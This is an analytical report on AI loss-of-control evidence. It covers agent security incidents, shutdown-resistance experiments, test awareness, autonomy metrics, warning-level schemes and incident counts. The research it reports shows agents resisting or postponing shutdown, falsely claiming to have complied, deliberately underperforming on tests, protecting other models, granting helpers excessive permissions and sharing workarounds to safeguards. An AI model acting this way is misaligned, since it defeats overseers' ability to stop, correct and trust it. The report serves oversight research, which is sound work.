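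All three tests also assess control over individual agents, which fits some of these incidents poorly. No agent on the wiki lasted more than a small part of the six weeks, but the practice of sharing answers continued because each new group of agents found the pages that earlier ones had left. The backup pages protected this shared information but did not keep any agent running. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. An operator who ends every run without removing such material may see the same behaviour in the next batch of agents.

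The other definitions add little. The $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues propose would probably exclude all four incidents, since no public damage estimate comes close to it. The Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face and AISI cases at Level 2 of its warning scale.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Techdirt objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American that developers built the agents to find security flaws and put them in faulty or deliberately permissive environments, and that the agents did what people had asked. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. On this view, calling the agents rogue hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

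The record supports much of this. AISI chose to allow internet access and did not watch the test live. OpenAI resumed testing in July without understanding what its agents had been doing. It later found that using the scaffold and standing instructions from ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent testing incidents involved different failures, but that "the common failure was that they weren’t being monitored".

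Mitchell's explanation fits the other two incidents less well. The agents on the German wiki were supposed to look up statistics, and nobody had asked them to hack anything, but they still shared ways around restrictions. Some also tried to tamper with the wiki. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called this a hacking attempt, though OpenAI disputes that description. In the other incident, MJ Rathbun was supposed to be contributing code.

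Poor configuration also can't explain why models behaved differently in the same test. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Still, all the models had internet access and most didn't misuse it, so the model matters as well as the set-up. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that the problem is probably hard to fix, since similar behaviour has appeared at several developers with enormous financial incentives to prevent it.

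In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) instead uses the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way its owner never intended. The term fits the AISI agents well, because they were trying to solve the challenge they had been set. It fits some of the OpenAI agents less well, because they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group. One of them noted that it had "diverged" from its original task.

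Even if the critics are right about the word, people may still have lost control. People can lose control of software that has no intentions. Knight Capital's malfunctioning router, for example, had no goals. None of the three tests in the table depends on what an agent was trying to do. Mitchell's emphasis on human decisions is compatible with this. If an operator gives an agent broad powers and then doesn't watch it, those decisions are part of how the operator lost control.

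An agent's intent does matter when people have to respond, which is why Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss. OpenAI's agents apparently weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. But when OpenAI closed one route, agents that were still trying to finish their tasks looked for another. Responders therefore have to plan for an opponent that adapts, even if nothing in its reasoning suggests hostility.

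## Measuring how independently an agent runs and whether it can be stopped

AISI's agents spent three days on the live internet before anyone noticed, and only better detection could have shortened that time. An operator who knows about an agent and keeps its logs can measure in advance how long it takes to stop the agent and how much the agent does without a person. The log must record the time of every human message, approval, action and stop command, along with what changed outside the agent.

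| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unattended time | Time since a person last gave the agent any input |
| Unattended actions | Number of tool calls the agent has made since then |
| Approval share | Actions that a person individually approved before they ran, divided by all actions that ran |
| Interruption rate | Turns that a person cut short, divided by all turns |
| Stopping time | Time from the stop command to the last change made by the agent or by anything it started |
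| Activity left | Number of processes, scheduled jobs and copies started by the agent that still exist at a stated time after the stop command |

A prompt sent by a scheduler doesn't count as human input, even if a person originally wrote it. The log should also record who sent each message, because messages from strangers count as human input. Otherwise an agent could seem closely supervised when its operator has been away for weeks.

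An agent's stopping time depends on which command it is measured from. Yue's agent took a few minutes to stop, measured from the first message telling it to stop, but close to zero measured from when Yue ended the processes on the computer.

### How long people leave agents alone

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy in late 2025 and early 2026. It measures turn duration, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

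The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models are only part of the explanation. Users may also have come to trust the tool and given it bigger tasks. The net figure is hard to interpret because faster models shorten turns while bigger tasks lengthen them.

Turn duration can also greatly understate how long an agent runs unattended. Suppose a timer starts a turn every half hour and each turn lasts 45 seconds. After a day without human input, the agent has worked for 36 minutes in total, but its longest turn is 45 seconds. Anthropic's duration figures cover only interactive sessions, so they presumably leave out most agents that run on a schedule.

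People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether experienced users seem to supervise more or less than new users therefore depends on whether we measure approvals or interruptions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that anybody is watching. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In 32% of cases the person supplied missing context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone. An uninterrupted turn looks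 the same in the log whether or not the user was watching.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. An operator who counts only human interruptions would miss these pauses.

Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build on its models is broader but less detailed. Some human involvement was apparent in 73% of tool calls overall, with 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Claude rated routine heartbeat checks among the most autonomous kinds of work, scoring them 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

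Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests from a customer's agent into a session, so it can't calculate how long the agent has gone without human input, although the operator easily could. In a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, running to April 2026, Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but this figure doesn't measure how long the agent runs without human input.

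*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, which avoids the cost and risk of a live test. An operator could learn this way that the code has no approval step, but not whether people read what they approve.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, expressed as the time a human expert would need. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can run alone, an interpretation that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects.

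METR estimates how long skilled people take on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

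An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent working through them at five times human speed would run for more than eight days but need a horizon of only about an hour.

Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It infers that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, though it notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The inference is reasonable as a rough impression, but the difference between the figures isn't a meaningful quantity.

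The time horizon still matters for risk because it bears on how much an agent could accomplish unsupervised. However, it has become less useful for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Palisade's experiments and the dispute over instructions

Usage data show how often people intervene, but very little about what an agent does when being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran the best-known experiments on this question in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes them in detail.

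Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, they told each model that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

The model's instruction to solve the problems conflicted with its instruction to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from solving them. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate at which they resisted it fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%.

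Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then argued that unclear instructions explained the result. When they told three models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to fetch problems, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models were trying to survive.

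Thorstad adds that the experiments covered a single harmless task and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer a survival drive, but they are less reassuring for an operator, because people in a hurry often write unclear instructions. The resistance rate under unclear instructions is evidence about how often a real stop command might fail, though the rate under clear instructions is better evidence about whether the model has an aim of its own.

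Palisade Research also ran the experiment with a robot. It reported in February 2026 that explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed much of the ambiguity. They took records of agents doing software work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. The request had six versions, from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

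Seven models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Across the 63,000 trials, the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were at most 0.3% in all three settings. Without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. Biyani and colleagues also planted stop requests that the agent should ignore in files and query results it read.

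| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Wrongly stopped at a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
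| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low rate of non-compliance is therefore not always a good sign. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for its operator, but it also usually stopped for anyone who could plant a request in a file. Fable 5 ignored almost every planted request, but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Much of the apparent resistance is probably uncertainty about who sent the request, which a signature can resolve.

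Agents don't always comply with a request, even when its signature shows that it is genuine. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed that one scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it, on the grounds that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

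Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the agent was told only that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes, with no instruction to stop. This fits the idea that these agents carry on mainly to finish their work, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. An agent protecting itself would have no reason to comply with this request more often than with the others.

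Most non-compliant agents on the two benchmarks issued the next command without refusing or postponing. An operator who searches the log for refusals would miss most of these cases.

### When an agent has to decide about itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found far higher rates by asking a different question. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied unauthorised actions.) In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated person raises a problem, the agent learns from its tools that the solution would shut down, replace, retrain or restrict it, and the person leaves the decision to the agent. A judge model rates the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules check the tool log for the necessary step.

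The 15 models avoided, delayed or objected to the step in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The step never happened in 70% of those runs, or about 18% of all runs. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with at most 1.1% of verifiable stop requests in any of Biyani and colleagues' three settings. A model can therefore obey nearly every direct order to stop and still protect itself most of the time when given the choice. The 64% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to tempt the agent and the simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision. Still, an operator who wants an agent to stop should order it to stop rather than ask it to decide.

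The results support both sides of the dispute about motives. The agent blocked the threatened outcome in 24% of runs when that outcome was deletion, and in 12% when it was restriction. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it had no such consequence. Neither result fits the view that agents resist only because of a misunderstanding.

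In other scenarios, resistance seems to come from concern for the work or for people. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs. It resisted in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, and many operators would welcome that objection. The method also counts an agent as delaying if it hands the decision back to the person, though this is arguably what a cautious agent should do. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its cases.

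Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that operators should measure what an agent does rather than what it says. In 35% of the runs that showed self-preservation, the agent promised to take the requested step but never did. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. Both would look like compliance to someone who read only the conversation.

They also found a partial remedy, which is to have the step happen by default unless the agent interferes. Fewer than half of the attempts to resist then blocked the outcome, compared with 82% when the agent had to take the step itself, although agents resisted slightly more often (in 35% of runs compared with 30%). Making a shutdown depend on the agent switching itself off is therefore poor design.

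Using one agent to stop another isn't a safe alternative either. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported research in which models tried to prevent other models from being shut down. When agents in SurvAIval resisted shutting down a related agent, such as their own subagent, they intervened directly in 70% of cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test of what agents do after a second model blocks one of their commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the barrier was in the working environment, such as a denied login, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Giving up one action is easier than abandoning the whole task, so these figures can't replace a shutdown test, but Astra's improvement over Sol is encouraging.

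### When the model recognises the test

A shutdown test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main suite of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and in highly autonomous tasks, which matter most here.

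The 29% is the share of transcripts in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not this changed its behaviour. The figure for later models is often higher. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Anthropic has seen the same trend in Claude Sonnet 5 but reports only modest effects on behaviour so far.

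Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave well. Two of the three models whose reasoning Zhang and colleagues saved identified nearly every run as a test and protected themselves anyway. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Test awareness could also bias results in the other direction, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be more reckless. In earlier security incidents, agents went out of bounds after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

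Realistic material makes a test somewhat harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request. The real developer sessions scored 0.43 before it and 0.79 with it, so the request itself was a strong clue. However, genuine transcripts from another collection averaged 0.81 with the same judges, so by this measure the sessions with the request still looked about as realistic as genuine ones. The models under test may also notice different clues than the judges did.

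### An agent that obeys while its job continues

Even a perfectly realistic shutdown test can miss activity that continues regardless of how the model responds. Suppose an operator asks an agent at 13:00 to repair a project's failing software tests. The agent takes 40 actions, 10 of which the operator approves individually. One of the 40 creates a job that will run every hour from 15:00, checking the project and fixing whatever has broken. At 14:00 the operator types "stop". The agent's last command finishes 20 seconds later, and the agent replies that it has stopped, but the hourly job is still scheduled.

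The reply is true of the conversation, but the scheduler starts a new turn at 15:00 and every hour after that. In each turn, the agent takes six actions over five minutes. The operator notices the next morning and deletes the job at 09:10, after it has run 19 times.

| Measure | At 14:05 | At 09:10, just before the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the stop command | Complied | Complied |
| Stopping time so far | 20 seconds | 19 hours 5 minutes |
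| Activity left | 1 scheduled job | 1 scheduled job |
| Unattended time | 5 minutes | 19 hours 10 minutes |
| Unattended actions | 1 | 115 |
| Approval share | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 154 (6%) |
| Interruption rate | 1 of 1 turn | 1 of 20 turns (5%) |

At 14:05, when the operator could have prevented all 19 runs, the problem shows up only in the count of activity left. The job wouldn't appear in a list of running processes, because it is only an entry in the scheduler's database until 15:00. By morning, the problem also shows up in stopping time and unattended actions. It never shows up in the interruption rate, which at 5% matches the rate for new users of Claude Code.

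An early measurement of stopping time is a minimum, because any later effect would increase it. If the last effect so far came twenty seconds after the stop command, the operator can't treat twenty seconds as final until they have waited longer than the longest gap between triggers, which is an hour for an hourly job and a week for a weekly one. If an outside event starts the job, such as a new file or a message, no waiting period is long enough, and the operator has to look for the trigger itself.

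These figures also require a log that covers the whole agent rather than a single session. If each scheduled run opens a new session, the original session's log ends at 14:00:20 and never shows the later runs. Biyani and colleagues would score this agent as fully compliant, though they acknowledge that a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't establish a lasting shutdown.

The leftover job may also have more power than the agent that created it. In OpenAI's simulated replays of internal coding work, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper that would repair failing checks. Without asking first, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. If the user had then told Astra to stop, the helper would presumably have kept running with all those permissions.

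The operator should get the list of leftover jobs from the scheduler, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Deleting the jobs by hand is also safer than asking the agent to do it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that when someone asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, it shut down others as well.

An operator can rehearse this on harmless work by letting the agent create an hourly job, telling the agent to stop, then checking the scheduler and waiting two hours to see whether the job still runs. A model that recognises the rehearsal might cancel its jobs more carefully than usual, so the operator should repeat the test, this time ending the agent's process from outside so that the model has no chance to cancel anything. Any job that still runs after that will also run after a real emergency stop.

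## Warning signs, warning levels and incident counts

An operator with good logs can measure how long one agent takes to stop. A government has no such logs, so it must rely on outside evidence to judge whether people in general are losing control of agents. Researchers have proposed warning levels, risk scores from laboratory tests, and counts of incidents that people report online.

### Seven indicators and a scale of warning levels

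*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies a method from military intelligence to AI. Cold War analysts listed things an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as deploying forces, and then watched for them. In the paper, an "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is a documented case of it.

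| Indicator | Meaning | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to comply | Gaps in the model's written reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the target is |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
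| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond the limits set | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one in training | Meeting a task's wording while defeating its purpose |
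| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | Unlogged changes to the model |

The indicators differ in how much an analyst has to infer. An unexpected network connection shows up in a log, but to call an agent's behaviour scheming, the analyst has to decide that the agent was hiding a goal and had not just misunderstood its instructions. None of the seven indicators covers how long an agent has run or whether anyone is watching it. The forgotten agent on the laptop would show at most one, goal misgeneralisation, because its near-identical forum posts satisfied its rule against stagnation without achieving much.

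Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define six levels. "Real use" in this table means use outside research and testing.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; and/or sporadic behaviours in real use |
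| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators that have become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safeguards |
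| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised control, ineffective corrections and harm at scale; and/or an AI that has successfully pursued misaligned goals by itself, with cascading effects |

They took no position on which level applied in February 2026.

### Whether two analysts would agree on a level

In August, IST placed three sets of incidents at Level 2: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the AISI security test, and Anthropic's hacking tests in which Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations. IST chose this level because the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems and all the cases pointed to one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

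IST's own findings could also support a higher warning level. It found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, and finding two in the same system is a sign of Level 3. It also reported that OpenAI's earlier models had encountered the same sandbox weakness and given up, which suggests growing sophistication, another sign of Level 3. In the AISI case, it found three indicators, a sign of Level 4. The agent in that case had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which an analyst could call strategic concealment.

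The scheme separates most of its conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear how many must hold. Two analysts who agree on the facts could therefore assign different levels. An analyst who requires all the main conditions for a level can keep the AISI case at Level 2, because AISI found no resulting harm and the agents were taking part in a test, not ordinary use. An analyst who accepts any one of the main conditions would put it at Level 4.

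The lenient reading also implies, oddly, that the world reached Level 4 in 2025, before the scheme existed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in the case of the coding agent that wiped a company's production database and created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss. But they describe the case as isolated and quickly contained.

Analysts could also disagree about whether a level describes the whole world or a single case, since Level 0 covers all the evidence in the world and part of Level 4 covers one case. The schemes that the IST levels are modelled on differ in the same way. Britain's terrorism threat level applies to a country at a given time, whereas the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema applies to one incident. If an IST level applies to the world, analysts also need to know how long an incident keeps it raised.

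Two analysts probably wouldn't reliably assign the same warning level to a case without further instructions. Agreement matters because the levels are supposed to help organisations decide how strongly to respond. IST developed the scheme through working-group discussions, interviews and tabletop exercises. It could test agreement by having analysts rate the same twenty cases separately.

### A risk score built from 13 aspects

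Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use test scores in place of an analyst's judgement. They group 13 aspects of a model's behaviour under three factors:

- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias towards AI over human interests, and sycophancy.
- **Harm-enabling capability:** autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
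- **Monitoring evasion:** situational awareness (recognising tests and monitoring), sandbagging (hiding abilities), deception, persuasion and sabotage.

A set of 29 tasks gives each model a score on every aspect. Huang and colleagues combine these into a score for each factor and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Huang and colleagues multiply the scores for the three factors because they think control is at risk only when all three are present, an idea they take partly from criminology. A model that scored 0.5 on each factor would get 0.125. The 13 models they tested got between 0.06 and 0.17. These figures aren't probabilities, and the researchers have no observed case of lost control from which to set a danger threshold.

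To test whether the score predicts failure, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 variations. The agents could alter themselves, sabotage rival agents, pursue a hidden goal or conspire with other agents. A run counted as a failure if the agent achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, missed it when reading the record. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

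That correlation is strong, but it comes from only 13 models. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because five of the models are from the Qwen family. When Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57, which means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

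The scenarios also limit what the score predicts. In one published example, the agent's standing instructions told it to archive malicious code in a hidden folder before deleting the official copy. An agent that did this was following a harmful instruction, whereas the agents at Hugging Face and AISI had no such instructions. The score may therefore be better at predicting which models will carry out a harmful plan they are given than which models would form one themselves.

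Multiplication is also a problem because it gives a low score to any model that is bad at evading monitors, even when there are none to evade. In AISI's test, for example, nobody was monitoring the agents live. METR's similar scheme of means, motive and opportunity handles this better because opportunity includes the company's safeguards, whereas Huang and colleagues measure only the model.

The researchers' most persuasive evidence is an experiment on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training it against the three motives on which it scored worst cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate further, to 22%. Training against all five motives also lowered the rate to 25% but did more damage to the model's general abilities. The scores therefore helped the researchers choose what to fix, whether or not such scores can forecast a disaster.

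The tests included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5, the models involved in the summer's incidents. A more demanding test would be to score new models before release and see which ones later cause incidents.

### How strong the experimental evidence is

Huang and colleagues treat their 13 aspects as measurable. In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed how well researchers had measured eight similar properties. Three members of the team separately rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. An "insufficient" rating on any of these criteria made the study's evidence "speculative". A study needed a "reasonable" rating on most of the criteria for its evidence to be rated "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the result was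 negative.

Some studies covered several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 assessments.

| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
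| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how the developer measures success. None of the 19 studies received a "reasonable" rating for how well its results apply outside the laboratory. Both self-preservation studies, for example, used artificial crises that made the threat to the model very obvious.

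The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only models available up to mid-2025, and two of its verdicts already look out of date. Its verdict on situational awareness was the least stable even then, since more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". Huang and colleagues found an average of 0.71 for situational awareness in newer models, compared with 0.21 for sabotage. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra often expressed awareness of being tested, which also suggests a real ability, though memorised test material could still inflate some scores.

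The review rated replication "speculative" because it had one study in favour, by Pan and colleagues, and one against, by Black and colleagues. Palisade's 2026 test of self-replication came too late for the review. If it were given the same rating as the study by Pan and colleagues, there would be two studies in favour and one against, and the verdict would probably become "weakly plausible".

Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight verdicts into one estimate because no validated model describes how the properties interact. The multiplication Huang and colleagues use is one candidate, but so far only their own simulations support it.

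More experiments may not fill the largest gap, because Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible to run. Evidence from ordinary use could help, and one British project collects it on a large scale.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. Its method, described in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), is to search X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI, contain words suggesting scheming or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The researchers require an image or link because they want transcripts, which show what the AI wrote or did, not just what somebody thought of it.

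Between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded those clearly unrelated to scheming, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored it out of 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour that makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5. The Centre then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents.

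Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, and only 30 scored 7 or more. One incident, MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, though one agent deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs.

The Centre calls these incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes misaligned behaviour without concealment and concealment without misalignment. In one, an AI invented the results of a trading test. Press reports call the incidents cases of "loss of control", but few would meet the stricter definitions, which require that control be extremely costly to regain. A chatbot that made up some figures would not meet that requirement.

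Unlike IST, the Centre measured whether its raters agreed. Two experts scored the same 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Opus's scores matched the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts matched each other, at 0.77. This suggests the scoring is reasonably consistent, but 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors. If Opus wrongly accepted one post in 500, about 370 of the 895 accepted posts would be mistakes.

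### The rise to March and the July figure

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A constant false-alarm rate can't explain the rise either, because the share of screened posts that Opus accepted rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

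In late August, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June total. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a secondary summary, gives the exact figure as 306, a rise of 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
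| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 (implied) | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls July a record. July may have had the most incidents of any calendar month, but its daily rate was about the same as in February and March. If the Centre used the same method throughout, the count fell by about half by June and then recovered, which is much less alarming than steady growth.

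A running total gives some support for this dip, although press accounts differ on the period it covers. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, while 0dev gives 1,664 as the total since the project began. If 0dev is right, the average from mid-March to the end of July was about seven incidents a day. As of early December, July appears to be the latest month with a public figure.

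The July figure may exclude the month's most serious incidents, because the Centre's published method leaves out behaviour in experiments and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. News of these incidents may still have raised the count by making people more likely to notice and post about strange behaviour.

Other databases can't confirm the trend because they collect different things. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incident IDs from May through July, covering every kind of AI harm, from fake images to rent-setting software. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that such databases rely on news stories and so miss technical incidents in which nobody is badly hurt. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an incident monitor entry for the Observatory's July count itself, so adding up totals from several databases could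 count the same events twice.

### What a count of posts leaves out

An incident is counted only if somebody uses an agent, the agent misbehaves, and the user notices and posts evidence on X. A change at any of these steps could raise the count.

Use is the most obvious one. The count has no denominator, meaning no figure for how many people used agents or how much work the agents did. Suppose use tripled while the count rose 4.9-fold. Incidents per user would then have risen by:

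4.9 / 3 ≈ 1.6

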